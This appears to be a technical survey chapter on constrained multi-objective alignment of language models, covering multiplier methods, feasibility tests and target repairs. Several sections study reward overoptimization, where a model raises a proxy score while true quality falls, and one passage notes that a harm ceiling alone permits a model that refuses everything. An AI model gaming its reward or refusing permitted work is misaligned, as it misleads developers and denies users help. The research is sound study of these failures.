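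All of MAP's targets were above the base model's levels on both values, so a method that always met its targets would have scored 100%. The comparison also used only about 20 sets of weights per method, so chance could easily account for the 17-point difference between the fine-tuned models, but less easily for the 34-point difference with sampling.

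## Floors, ceilings and exact targets when the measures are imperfect

MAP fixes its weights before training, so it can't correct them when the trained model misses a target. Other methods adjust the weights during training based on the model's latest scores. With either approach, the developer must choose whether each target is a floor, a ceiling or an exact level, and what the model should maximize within those limits. The kind of target matters most when a score can keep rising while the quality it stands for gets worse.

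### Weights that move during training

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, write the problem in a general form that combines weights and floors:

maximize Σ wₖ · (average of rₖ) − β · KL, so that the average of rⱼ is at least bⱼ for every value j with a floor

Each floor gets a multiplier λⱼ, which acts as the weight on that value. Training alternates between two steps. It first updates the model to raise the weighted sum under the present multipliers. It then measures the averages and changes each multiplier:

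new λⱼ = max(0, old λⱼ + step size · (bⱼ − average of rⱼ))

With a floor of 45 and a step size of 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.05 if the average is 40 and falls by 0.05 if the average is 50, but it never goes below zero. A ceiling works the same way with the signs reversed, so the multiplier becomes a penalty. For an exact target, the multiplier can also go below zero, which pushes down a score that is too high.

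*Safe RLHF* used this method to train Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, with a ceiling on average harm. Over three rounds, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the model more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the moving multiplier, because each round also brought new preference data and new scoring models, and the last two added prompts written to provoke harmful responses.

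In a separate, more direct test of the multiplier, the researchers trained with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one value at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still rated the results below those of the moving multiplier. A fixed weight between those tested might have done as well, but the comparison does show the practical advantage of a multiplier, which is adjusted toward the right weight within a single run.

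Chittepu and colleagues list two later methods that changed the constraint. One requires the harm limit to hold with high confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of its average. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains models that read images and text under two ceilings, one on giving usable help with harmful requests and one on refusing. A ceiling on harmful help alone would allow a model that refuses everything.

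### Why the multiplier overshoots

A multiplier keeps rising as long as the average is below the floor, so it peaks when the average reaches the floor. It is then too high, so the average climbs past the floor. The multiplier starts to fall, but it stays too high for a while and later falls too far.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple system in which each side responds only to the other. Let x be the average score minus the floor, and y the multiplier minus its correct value. Each round adds α · y to x and subtracts α · x from y, using the values from the round before. With α = 0.5 and an average that starts 10 points below the floor, the results are:

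| Round | Average minus floor | Multiplier minus correct value | Average minus floor with optimistic updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | −7.5 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 15 | 5 |
| 6 | 18.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 20.6 | −13.1 | −1.9 |

Each round of the plain updates multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), an increase of about 12%. Real training is less extreme, because the KL penalty pulls the model toward a definite solution and damps the swings. But Li and colleagues point out that nothing similar holds the multiplier in place. The usual guarantees therefore cover only the average over all rounds, while developers normally release the model from the last round.

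Li and colleagues' remedy is the optimistic update in the last column. In each round, the algorithm predicts the next model and multiplier, then uses those predictions to update both. They prove that the latest model converges to the best solution if some model exceeds every floor by a margin, the rewards are bounded and the base model gives every response some probability. This proof assumes that training can choose any distribution of responses. For a neural network, they prove only that training ends near the solution, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

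Some simpler remedies modify the basic update, which responds only to the accumulated shortfall. A 2020 method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel adds terms for the present shortfall and how fast it is changing. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, these terms reduce oscillation and overshoot. *Safety as a Budget* smooths the averages over recent batches before changing the multipliers, so that one unusual batch has less effect.

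### Floors applied while the model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* applies floors while the model writes, without training it, so a developer can give different users different floors. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one value, such as helpfulness, and sets floors on the others. At each step, it samples ten candidate tokens, estimates how the finished response would score after each one, and calculates the multipliers. It then picks a token at random, favoring those with higher weighted sums.

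A pilot experiment tested whether a floor on harmlessness makes sense. The researchers had the model Zephyr-7B-β respond to safety-related prompts and scored the responses with a reward model. The scores ran from −36 to 0, and the researchers divided them into six equal ranges. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. The description implies 20 responses in each range, or 40 scoring −12 or higher. With so few responses, an observed 90% is compatible with a true share from about 77% to 96%.

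In the main experiment, GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a baseline model. The win-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the method's response was at least as good as the baseline's. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, which combines the values in a weighted sum while the model writes. But MOD scored higher on harmlessness. The two methods made different trade-offs, since the researchers had set SITAlign's floor at −12 because this gave a win-tie rate of 50% for harmlessness. MOD might have matched SITAlign's helpfulness with a lower weight on harmlessness. The result shows that a modest floor still allows helpful responses, but it doesn't show that a floor works better than a well-chosen weight.

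The floor also doesn't guarantee that each response scores at least −12, because it applies to the expected final score at each token. Suppose two continuations are possible, one leading to a score of −2 and the other to −22. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected score of −12, which meets the floor, although half the responses will score −22. SITAlign applies the floor again at the next token, which can keep a response from scoring below −12 if a better continuation is still available. A floor on the expected score at each token is still stricter than a floor on the average over all prompts.

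The multiplier is only approximate as well. To save time, SITAlign replaces the dual function with a parabola around λ = 0 and uses the parabola's turning point as the multiplier. This approximation is worst for strict floors. In the earlier example, half the base model's answers are good, so the variance is 0.25 and the parabola gives λ = (target − 0.5)/0.25. For a target of 80%, λ is 1.2 instead of 1.39, and 77% of answers are good. For a target of 99%, λ is 1.96 instead of 4.60, and only 88% are good.

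The formula printed in the paper also mistakenly uses the curvature of Z, where the dual contains ln Z, so it divides by the average squared score instead of the variance. Suppose the base model's harmlessness scores form a bell curve with mean −15 and standard deviation 5, and the floor is −12. Leaving helpfulness aside and setting β to 1, the correct multiplier is 3/25 = 0.12. The printed formula gives 3/(15² + 5²) = 0.012, which raises the average only to −14.7. A developer can avoid the error by first subtracting the base model's average score from every score and from the floor.

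The threshold of −12 is specific to one reward model, and another model would need a different threshold. It also comes from responses that Zephyr generated normally, whereas SITAlign searches for responses that score well, and some of these may score above −12 for reasons unrelated to harmlessness. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces this problem.

### When a higher score means a worse model

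The problem is overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising the measured reward lowers the true reward. A practical sign, from Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), is that the score rises from one training step to the next while an independent assessment of quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without needing human ratings at every step. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model for the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the large one. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large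 model's score rose at first and then fell.

The curve depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. If the developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the true reward follows

true reward = d · (a − b · d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for instance, the true reward peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing the best of 60,000 lowers it to 0.66. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d · (a − b · ln d), with different constants. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher true rewards.

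The KL penalty did not increase the true reward at a given distance from the starting model, so it acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Doing without a separate reward model does not prevent the decline either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, and that correcting for response length did not remove the decline.

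An imperfect measure doesn't always produce such a curve. Wahi gives the example of a score that equals true quality plus a constant, which ranks all responses correctly, so maximizing it does no harm. Distance from the base model doesn't reliably predict harm either, because a model can move far in a direction where the measure is accurate, or move slightly and reach responses that the measure scores wrongly. A limit on the KL divergence may therefore stop one model too early and another too late.

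A floor can be misleading even before true quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues consider a score that is the true value plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, responses that score 2 have a true value of only 1 on average, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. A developer who wants an average true value of 2 would have to set the floor at about 4.

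### Six objectives on one task

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) compared floors, ceilings and exact targets. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's wording matched the line a person had written. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned both lines the same intent, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

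Moskovitz and colleagues measured true quality by averaging three other measures of similarity to the human line and three measures of diversity, rather than by human judgment. They chose these measures so that pushing either reward too far would lower the result. The experiment can therefore show how different methods cope with overoptimization, but not how often it happens.

"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" studies models trained on two rewards, METEOR and intent. The researchers first trained models on each reward alone, with no KL penalty. Both times, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward level where the fall begins the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation scores at different levels of both rewards to find the best combination. Because the rewards are correlated, the surface's highest point was not at the two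 separate proxy points. Targets based on this joint peak produced better models than targets based on each reward alone. The main comparison used levels of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

Moskovitz and colleagues describe six objectives and compare the last five in their main experiment:

| Method | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without KL | Maximize the weighted sum | Not in the main comparison |
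| PPO | Maximize the weighted sum and stay close to the base model | Below the two best |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize the weighted squared distance to both proxy points | Below the two best |
| All-PPO | Maximize the weighted sum with a ceiling on each reward | Below the two best; unstable |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the base model with a floor on each reward | Second best; intent rose past its proxy point |
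| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the base model and hit both proxy points exactly | Best at the end, by a small margin |

Moskovitz and colleagues tuned the approaches by a similar amount, using ten trial runs each to choose the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT, and ten to find the proxy points. When they trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO held up better. A fixed weight suits a particular length of training, whereas a multiplier can fall once the reward is high enough.

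PPO-SAT used the same target levels as ξ-PPO and did worse, so the targets alone don't explain ξ-PPO's better result. PPO-SAT still needs fixed weights to set how much each miss matters. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that adjusting the multipliers along with the model helps in itself, since training may not reach the solution even with the correct multipliers if they are held fixed.

The poor result for All-PPO is weak evidence against ceilings, because All-PPO also differs from μ-PPO and ξ-PPO in what it maximizes. It pushes each reward up and then penalizes it for being too high, and in one run the multipliers and rewards swung widely. But a ceiling must be paired with something that pushes the reward up. If the only goal were to stay close to the base model, an unchanged model would meet any ceiling above its current reward.

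Small errors in the targets mattered. With both targets 10% lower, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. With both 10% higher, it pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and quality fell. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the targets within a single run. Their search tests three pairs of targets, replaces the worst pair with a more promising one, and repeats. It produced good models with much less computation, but the range of attainable targets was small, which made the search easier. It still required the evaluation score throughout the run.

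### What each form protects against

Suppose a helpfulness score matches real helpfulness up to 70, but above that, each extra point comes from padding and lowers real helpfulness by one point. Suppose also that training can push the score to 90 without breaking a floor on harmlessness. The developer's instruction for helpfulness then has these effects:

| Instruction for helpfulness | Score | Real helpfulness |
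|---|---|---|
| Maximize | 90 | 50 |
| Floor of 70, with nothing else raising the score | 70 | 70 |
| Floor of 70, while training for another value raises the score to 85 | 85 | 55 |
| Maximize up to a ceiling of 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Maximize up to a ceiling of 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Maximize up to a ceiling of 60 | 60 | 60 |

*Safe RLHF* and SITAlign follow the first row for helpfulness. They maximize it with no upper limit, so only the pull toward the base model restrains it. Their limits on harm do reduce the pressure on the harm measure once the model meets them. MAP and μ-PPO are better protected because they maximize closeness to the base model and don't reward any score for exceeding its floor.

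Even so, a score can rise past its floor when it is correlated with another score that is being raised. Suppose two measures follow bell curves with standard deviation σ and a correlation of +0.5. The first has a floor 0.84σ above the base model's average, and the second has a floor 0.2σ above it. Meeting the first floor takes a weight of 0.84/σ on the first measure, which also raises the second by 0.42σ, more than twice what its floor requires. The second measure's weight is then zero, and it can't go negative to bring the measure back down to its floor. With an exact target of 0.2σ, the weight can go negative, and it falls to −0.29/σ. The weight on the first measure then has to rise to 0.99/σ, and the KL divergence rises from 0.35 to 0.39 nats. Something similar may have happened to μ-PPO, whose intent score kept rising past its proxy point.

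A ceiling or an exact target prevents this, but the developer has to know where to put it and can't tell from the score alone when it has stopped being useful. To find the level of 70 in the example, people have to rate responses from models at several levels of the score. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tested needs some access to the true standard. Collecting these ratings can be expensive, because a developer needs roughly 1,500 at each level to tell whether a fall in acceptable responses from 60% to 55% is more than chance.

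This problem is easier to avoid for some measures than for others. If people count harmful responses directly, fewer is better, so an upper limit is enough. Responses can be too long or too short, but users can say what range they want. A learned score for helpfulness needs a floor where responses become acceptable and a ceiling where ratings stop improving. The floor and ceiling can differ, and a band from 65 to 75 gives training more room than an exact target of 70 and implies less precision about where the decline begins.

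### A steady score with changing quality

Quality may still vary when the score has a ceiling. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues as keeping the reward below the proxy point, and tests it on a larger model, Alpaca-7B. The tests used three sizes of reward model, with a separate, larger reward model as the standard. The constraint worked as intended, keeping the reward near its limit, but the score from the larger reward model kept changing and training was unstable.

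Different responses can earn the same score, so a model whose score stays constant can still drift toward responses that the measure scores inaccurately. An exact target doesn't prevent this, because it constrains only the score. So developers have to keep checking quality after the score reaches its target, even if the target was originally set correctly.

Dai and colleagues restrict the responses instead of the score. Their method penalizes words that would be out of place in the reward model's training data. In their experiments, the reward model agreed with the larger model used as the standard on 76% of comparisons involving familiar responses and on 58% of those involving unfamiliar ones, not far above chance. With the penalty, the scores from both models rose throughout training, for all three sizes of reward model. The standard was again a model, so the result may not carry over fully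 to human judges.

In their review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) recommend both limiting how much training changes the model and adjusting the reward, for example by making extra points count for less at high scores. They argue that neither is enough alone, because limiting changes to the model doesn't fix an unreliable measure, and a better-shaped reward still fails under strong enough optimization.

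A reward that levels off resembles a ceiling, but it applies to each response rather than to the average, so a poor answer can't offset a padded one.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on new responses as the language model changes. Wang, Tian and colleagues report that this slows overoptimization, though each round helps less than the one before. Retraining also changes the scale on which developers set the floors and ceilings, so people have to judge responses again to find the new levels.

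## What to do when the targets cannot all be met

Even carefully chosen floors can be impossible to meet together. Models A (90, 20) and C (20, 90) each have helpfulness and harmlessness scores that add up to 110, while B (50, 50) and D (46, 46) have lower totals. An assistant that picks among the four at random therefore can't have an average total above 110. Average floors of 60 on both values require a total of 120, so no single model or random mixture of them can meet both floors.

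A trained model can also miss floors that are possible. The developer has to find out which has happened, because each cause calls for a different response:

| Cause | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No reachable model meets the targets | A test on sampled responses finds no mixture that meets them, and more samples don't change this | Change the targets or the base model |
| Training failed to find such a model | Sampling, or another training method, does meet them | Change the training |
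| The sample is too small | The answer changes as data are added | Collect more responses |

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, give an example of targets that were missed because training failed. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters under five ceilings on average harm, from 0 down to −12. *Safe RLHF* met the three loosest ceilings but missed −9 and −12. Their own method, HC-RLHF, met all five, which shows that the two strictest ceilings could be met. During training, HC-RLHF adds a margin for uncertainty to the measured harm, so it aims for a level below the ceiling. They ran each method only once per ceiling, so the result is weak evidence of how often *Safe RLHF* fails.

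Models also fail more often when a prompt contains more constraints, but that doesn't prove the constraints conflict. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO met all five constraints on about 12% of prompts that had five. A stabilized version of the algorithm raised this to roughly 20% on the same prompts.

HC-RLHF also shows how too little data can look like failure. After training, it tests the model on prompts it has set aside and calculates an upper bound:

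upper bound = average harm + t · s/√m

Here m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their harm scores, and t depends on the required confidence. If the bound is above the ceiling, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Suppose the ceiling is 0, the measured average is −0.4, s is 5 and the required confidence is 90%. With 100 responses the bound is about +0.2 and the model fails, but with 4,000 the bound is −0.3 and it passes.

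### Testing whether targets are feasible

Targets on averages are feasible if some mixture of the available outcomes meets them all. Dima and colleagues prove that, for their agents, every average a policy can reach is a mixture of the averages of policies that never randomize. A linear program can search for a suitable mixture. Its unknowns are the shares of the outcomes, which must add up to 1 and bring every average to at least its floor.

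If there is no such mixture, some set of weights proves it. With a weight of 1 on each value, the targets (60, 60) score 120, and no model scores above 110. In general, a set of floors is infeasible exactly when there are weights, none of them negative, for which

weighted sum of the targets > highest weighted sum of any outcome

A weighted sum can't select B from the four models, but it can show that a developer is asking for too much.

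The search for weights that MAP uses arrives at this proof by itself. Suppose the base model answers as each of the four models a quarter of the time. With a weight of t on both values, the dual function is

g = 120t − ln(average of e^(t · total score)) ≥ 120t − 110t = 10t

so g grows without limit as the weights rise. For feasible targets, g can never exceed the KL divergence of a model that meets them. Reweighting n equally likely responses can't produce a divergence above ln n, so the developer can stop the search and report infeasibility once g passes ln n. For the four models, ln 4 is 1.39, and g reaches 1.46 at t = 0.1. For a sample of 2,000 responses, the limit is 7.6.

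Growing weights alone are a less reliable sign that the targets are infeasible. An even mixture of A and C meets floors of 55, so these floors are feasible, but only just. The weights still grow without limit, because no finite weight removes B and D completely, while g levels off at ln 2, or about 0.69. MAP treats any search that fails to converge as infeasible, so it can reject targets that are only just feasible.

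A language model can only mix responses to the same prompt. The test should therefore take the best weighted score for each prompt, average these scores over the prompts, and compare the result with the weighted targets. MAP can accept impossible targets because it pools responses to different prompts.

A multiplier's growth is harder to interpret when the multiplier is adjusted during training. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent was given the impossible constraint of never touching the ground, and the multiplier kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed. But *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) points out that a multiplier also grows early in training when the target is possible and the agent hasn't learned the task yet. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) treats a very large multiplier as a sign that the constraint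 can't be met in a given situation, while a violation with a moderate multiplier may still be fixable. Someone has to decide what counts as very large, so a rising multiplier is a reason to run the feasibility test but can't replace it.

### How a sample can give the wrong answer

Suppose one response in 1,000 scores 90 on both values, and all the others score like the four models. Floors of 60 are then feasible, because both averages are 60 if one seventh of responses are these rare ones and the rest are split equally between A and C. But a sample of 2,000 responses contains no rare ones 14% of the time, and the test then wrongly shows that the floors are infeasible. With 500 responses, this happens 61% of the time.

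A positive answer can also depend on a single score. If the sample contains only one response at (90, 90), that score may be an error of the reward model. Meeting the floors would also require making such responses about 143 times as likely, which training may not achieve. People should read the responses with the most weight in the mixture.

The more values there are, the harder it is to meet all their targets at once. Dima and colleagues calculate how many outcomes it takes to surround a target when the outcomes lie in random directions from it. The average is 2d + 1 for d measures, which is 5 outcomes for two measures and 13 for six. This applies to exact targets well inside the reachable range. Floors are easier to meet, and ambitious targets near the edge of the range take more outcomes.

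Statisticians have the same difficulty when they reweight data to satisfy several equations. *Empirical Likelihood Weighted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2020) warns that the multipliers may not exist when samples are small or there are many constraints. One of its remedies adds two artificial data points so that the sample surrounds the target. For a language model, this would mean inventing responses that the model may never give, so drawing more real ones is safer.

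More data doesn't always help. In *Resilient Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) construct a problem whose best solution lies exactly on two limits. Any estimation error makes that solution appear to break one of them, so the test rejects it at every sample size. Loosening the limits by slightly more than the likely error fixes this, but loosening them too much allows a solution that violates the real limits.

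Reporting only that the targets are infeasible also leaves out how far off they are. *Adjusted empirical likelihood with high-order precision* (2010) criticizes a similar verdict in statistics for not distinguishing a badly wrong value from one that is nearly right. With the four models, floors of 56 and floors of 90 are both infeasible, but the floors of 56 are only one point too high on each value.

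### Finding the targets that conflict

With many targets, the developer also needs to know which ones conflict. Gurobi, a company that makes optimization software, describes a tool that finds an "irreducible inconsistent subsystem". This is a set of requirements that can't all be met together, but if any one is removed, the rest can be.

Suppose the four models also have truthfulness scores of 80 for A, 75 for B, 50 for C and 70 for D, and the developer wants averages of at least 60 for helpfulness, 60 for harmlessness and 70 for truthfulness. A simple procedure removes the targets one at a time, and puts a target back only if the others are feasible without it:

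- Without helpfulness, the other two targets still conflict. A mixture with a harmlessness of 60 reaches a truthfulness of at most 68.75, so the helpfulness target stays out.
- Without harmlessness, only truthfulness remains, and A meets that target. The harmlessness target goes back in.
- Without truthfulness, only harmlessness remains, and C meets that target. The truthfulness target goes back in.

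The conflict is therefore between harmlessness and truthfulness. If we had started with truthfulness instead, we would have found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Gurobi notes that there may be several such sets of conflicting targets and that its tool doesn't necessarily return the smallest. Here harmlessness is in both sets, so lowering its floor alone can resolve both conflicts. A floor of 47 works, because a mixture of 8 parts A, 4 parts B and 5 parts C averages 60 for helpfulness, 47.6 for harmlessness and 70 for truthfulness.

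Checking targets in pairs doesn't show whether they can all be met together. Suppose three models score (90, 90, 0), (90, 0, 90) and (0, 90, 90) on three values, and each value has a floor of 70. For any two values, one of the models meets both floors, but meeting all three requires a total of at least 210, and each model's total is only 180.

Gurobi also recommends separating the requirements that a user can change from those that are fixed. If a contract sets the harmlessness floor at 60, the developer can exclude it from the candidates for change. The developer then learns that the other two targets are too high for that floor.

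### Four repairs and their value judgments

Suppose the developer currently uses D and wants to get as close as possible to (60, 60). There are several ways to lower the targets:

| Repair | New targets | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Move both back in proportion | (55, 55) | Both values should make the same share of their planned progress from D |
| Secure harmlessness first | (50, 60) | No gain in helpfulness makes up for missing the harmlessness floor |
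| Secure helpfulness first | (60, 50) | No gain in harmlessness makes up for missing the helpfulness floor |
| Charge for each relaxation, with harmlessness four times as expensive | (52, 58) | The developer can say how bad each shortfall is |

Each repair falls short by 10 points in total, so they tie if we add up the shortfalls, as weighted goal programming with equal weights does.

Wang and colleagues find the proportional repair by testing points on the line from the current averages to the targets, halving the interval each time. Starting from D, the halfway point (53, 53) is feasible, but the next point tested, (56.5, 56.5), is not. The search converges on (55, 55), which is 64% of the way to the targets.

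This strongly favours the starting model, although it looks neutral. If the developer currently uses A, the line from (90, 20) to (60, 60) leaves the feasible region at once, because the total rises above 110. The procedure then returns A's own scores, with a harmlessness of 20. The developer can prevent this by first lowering any current score that is above its target. The line then starts at (60, 20), and the repair gives (60, 50). The result still depends on the starting model, since C would lead to (50, 60), but the procedure no longer preserves a surplus above the target.

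Wang and colleagues' second procedure raises the targets one by one in order of priority. As printed, it can't find feasible targets when the user's own are infeasible, because it starts from those and only tries higher values. If (60, 60) is infeasible, so is any pair that raises either target. The search therefore stays at (60, 60), and the procedure returns that pair as feasible.

It should instead start from D's scores, which are feasible by definition. It must also stop each increase at the user's target, so that it raises harmlessness to 60 and then helpfulness to 50. Otherwise, it would raise harmlessness as far as possible while helpfulness stays at 46, which gives (46, 64).

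In the last repair in the table, which follows Hounie and colleagues, the developer sets a penalty for relaxing each target. Here the total penalty is the square of the helpfulness relaxation plus four times the square of the harmlessness relaxation. The two relaxations must add up to 10, and the penalty is smallest when helpfulness is relaxed by 8 points and harmlessness by 2. In training, the method relaxes a target until its multiplier equals the rate at which the penalty is rising, so the multiplier of an impossible target can't keep growing forever. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) extend the idea to agents in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where they search for the policy and the constraint levels together.

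The approach also relaxes targets that are feasible but hard to meet. In the earlier example, where half the base model's answers are good, a target of 99% is feasible with a weight of 4.60. If lowering the target by a share u costs 25u², the method lowers it to about 94%. That is reasonable for a preference but not for a requirement. The shape of the cost determines how far the method still behaves like one with targets. Hounie and colleagues show that if the cost is instead proportional to the relaxation, the method becomes a fixed weighted sum, as long as the model doesn't exceed the original targets.

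### How often MAP's targets were infeasible

MAP's search rejected the combined 80th-percentile targets for OPT-1.3B but accepted them for Llama2-7B-chat. For OPT-1.3B, it accepted the humor, helpfulness and harmlessness targets separately, so the problem was combining them with each other and with the floors on text quality. The paper doesn't say which of these targets conflicted.

The rejection also depended on the task and the measures. When OPT-1.3B continued film reviews, the search accepted 80th-percentile targets for positiveness, helpfulness and harmlessness together, with the same minimums for text quality. A rejection therefore applies only to the model, prompts and measures tested.

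Wang and colleagues also tested how the number of values matters in the Llama2-7B-chat setting. For each number from two to six, they drew 50 sets of ambitious targets, with every target between the 80th percentile and the highest score in the sample. They moved from the base model's averages toward each set, making at most ten checks along the way. The average share of checks passed fell from roughly 0.95 with two values to roughly 0.7 with six.

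These figures measure how far the model can move toward a set of targets, not the share of sets that were feasible. A set that passes seven of ten checks is infeasible, but the model can go about 70% of the way toward it. Some decline was inevitable, because adding a target can never make an infeasible set feasible. The experiment suggests that ambitious targets often need to be relaxed only partway, although pooling the prompts may make the results too optimistic.

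With modest targets, between the base model's averages and the 70th percentile, every check passed. Wang and colleagues say this was guaranteed because the earlier test accepted 80th-percentile targets. That holds for humor, helpfulness and harmlessness, since lowering a feasible target keeps it feasible. But the earlier test only required the three text-quality measures to match the base model's averages, so it doesn't guarantee that higher targets for them can be met.

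### Refusing, repairing or using weights

A weighted sum never runs into this problem. Hounie and colleagues note that training without constraints always has a solution, while training with them may not. If the developer who wants (60, 60) uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the method selects A without indicating that the targets were impossible to meet. The developer has to notice that a harmlessness of 20 is far from 60. The result is still useful when any improvement is welcome, but anyone who uses weights should write down the levels they hope for and compare them with the result.

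The opposite approach is to refuse to return a model. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposed that an algorithm should return "No Solution Found" when the data can't establish that its behaviour meets the requirements. This suits a safety floor that a law or contract imposes, because releasing a model that misses the floor is worse than a delay. But an algorithm that always refuses also follows this rule, so the developer has to count refusals against the algorithm. Refusing also leaves the previous model in use, and that model may miss the floor by more than the rejected one does.

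Some systems can't stop while people reconsider the targets. *Resilient Control* (2020) describes controllers that respond to a severe disruption by changing their requirements to save part of the mission. It adds that deciding which requirement to violate, and by how much, is difficult even with a moderate number of possible disruptions. The developer should therefore choose in advance the rule the system will use to relax its targets.

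A silent repair is dangerous because people keep relying on the original number. If a tool changes (60, 60) to (60, 50) without reporting it, the safety team may approve a release on the assumption that harmlessness averages 60. The tool should report the conflicting targets, the levels it chose and the rule it used. The developer should also limit how far it can change the targets. If the developer fixes harmlessness at 60 and allows helpfulness to fall no lower than 55, even the best repair, (50, 60), lowers helpfulness too far, and the tool should stop and prompt the developer for a decision.

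## Exploring the reachable trade-offs before fixing the targets

Developers would need fewer repairs if they knew which combinations of scores were reachable before they set targets. They usually have to guess, as with the harmlessness floor of 89 that lowered helpfulness by 55 points among models E, F and G. *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013) describes the same difficulty for doctors who plan radiation treatment. If a plan meets all the goals, the doctor may wonder whether a better one exists. If no plan does, someone has to decide which goal to sacrifice. In both cases, goal programming returns a single plan and offers no natural way to look at the alternatives.

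People can state their preferences before, during or after the search for a solution. If they fix weights or targets beforehand, one optimization is enough, but they choose without seeing the options. If they wait until afterwards, someone first has to compute a whole set of Pareto-efficient solutions. In an interactive method, they look at one solution during the search, say what should change, and get another. This saves computation when each reaction brings the search closer to what they want, but they have to wait for each new solution.

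### One round of an interactive method

Suppose an assistant picks at random among models A, B and C, and the developer cares about its average helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. On these three values, A scores (90, 20, 80), B scores (50, 50, 75) and C scores (20, 90, 50). The assistant now uses A and C equally often, so its averages are (55, 55, 65). Every mixture of A, B and C is Pareto-efficient, because weighting the three scores by 11, 17 and 14 gives each of these models the same total, 2,450, and gives a fourth model, D, a lower total.

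In a reference-point method, the developer names a desired level for each value, say (60, 50, 75). No mixture reaches all three. The achievement function described earlier returns (57.4, 47.4, 72.4), which misses each level by 2.6 points. If the developer lowers the helpfulness level from 60 to 55 and runs it again, the result is (53.7, 48.7, 73.7), and each shortfall halves to 1.3 points.

NIMBUS, a method that Kaisa Miettinen and Marko Mäkelä developed in the 1990s, starts from the present solution instead. For each value, the developer says whether it should improve as far as possible, improve to a stated level, stay where it is, worsen to a stated level at most, or change freely. Since the present solution is efficient, the developer has to let at least one value worsen to improve another. Suppose they want as much truthfulness as possible, keep helpfulness at its present 55 and let harmlessness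 fall to 50. The best mixture is then 29% A, 50% B and 21% C, with scores of (55, 50, 71.1). Truthfulness has risen by about six points and harmlessness has fallen by five. The developer can accept this, go back, or ask for another change from here.

### Sliders for weights and sliders for levels

Software for exploring trade-offs often has a slider for each value, which may set either a weight or a level. Suppose training can produce a continuous range of models from C to A, with the most balanced one scoring 60 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. One such range is

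helpfulness = 55 + u + b, harmlessness = 55 − u + b, where b = 5 · (1 − u²/35²)

and u runs from −35 (model C) to 35 (model A). With weight w on helpfulness, the weighted sum is highest at u = 122.5 · (2w − 1), or at the nearer end of the range if that number lies outside it:

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.35 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.40 | 33 | 82 |
| 0.45 | 47 | 72 |
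| 0.50 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.55 | 72 | 47 |
| 0.60 | 82 | 33 |
| 0.65 to 1 | 90 | 20 |

More than two thirds of the slider's range has no effect on the scores, and in the rest each step of 0.05 moves them by up to 14 points. The useful range is narrower when the front is flatter. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real model. Asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model gave nearly the same answer with equal weights as with all the weight on one of the two values, but a clearly different answer with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30.

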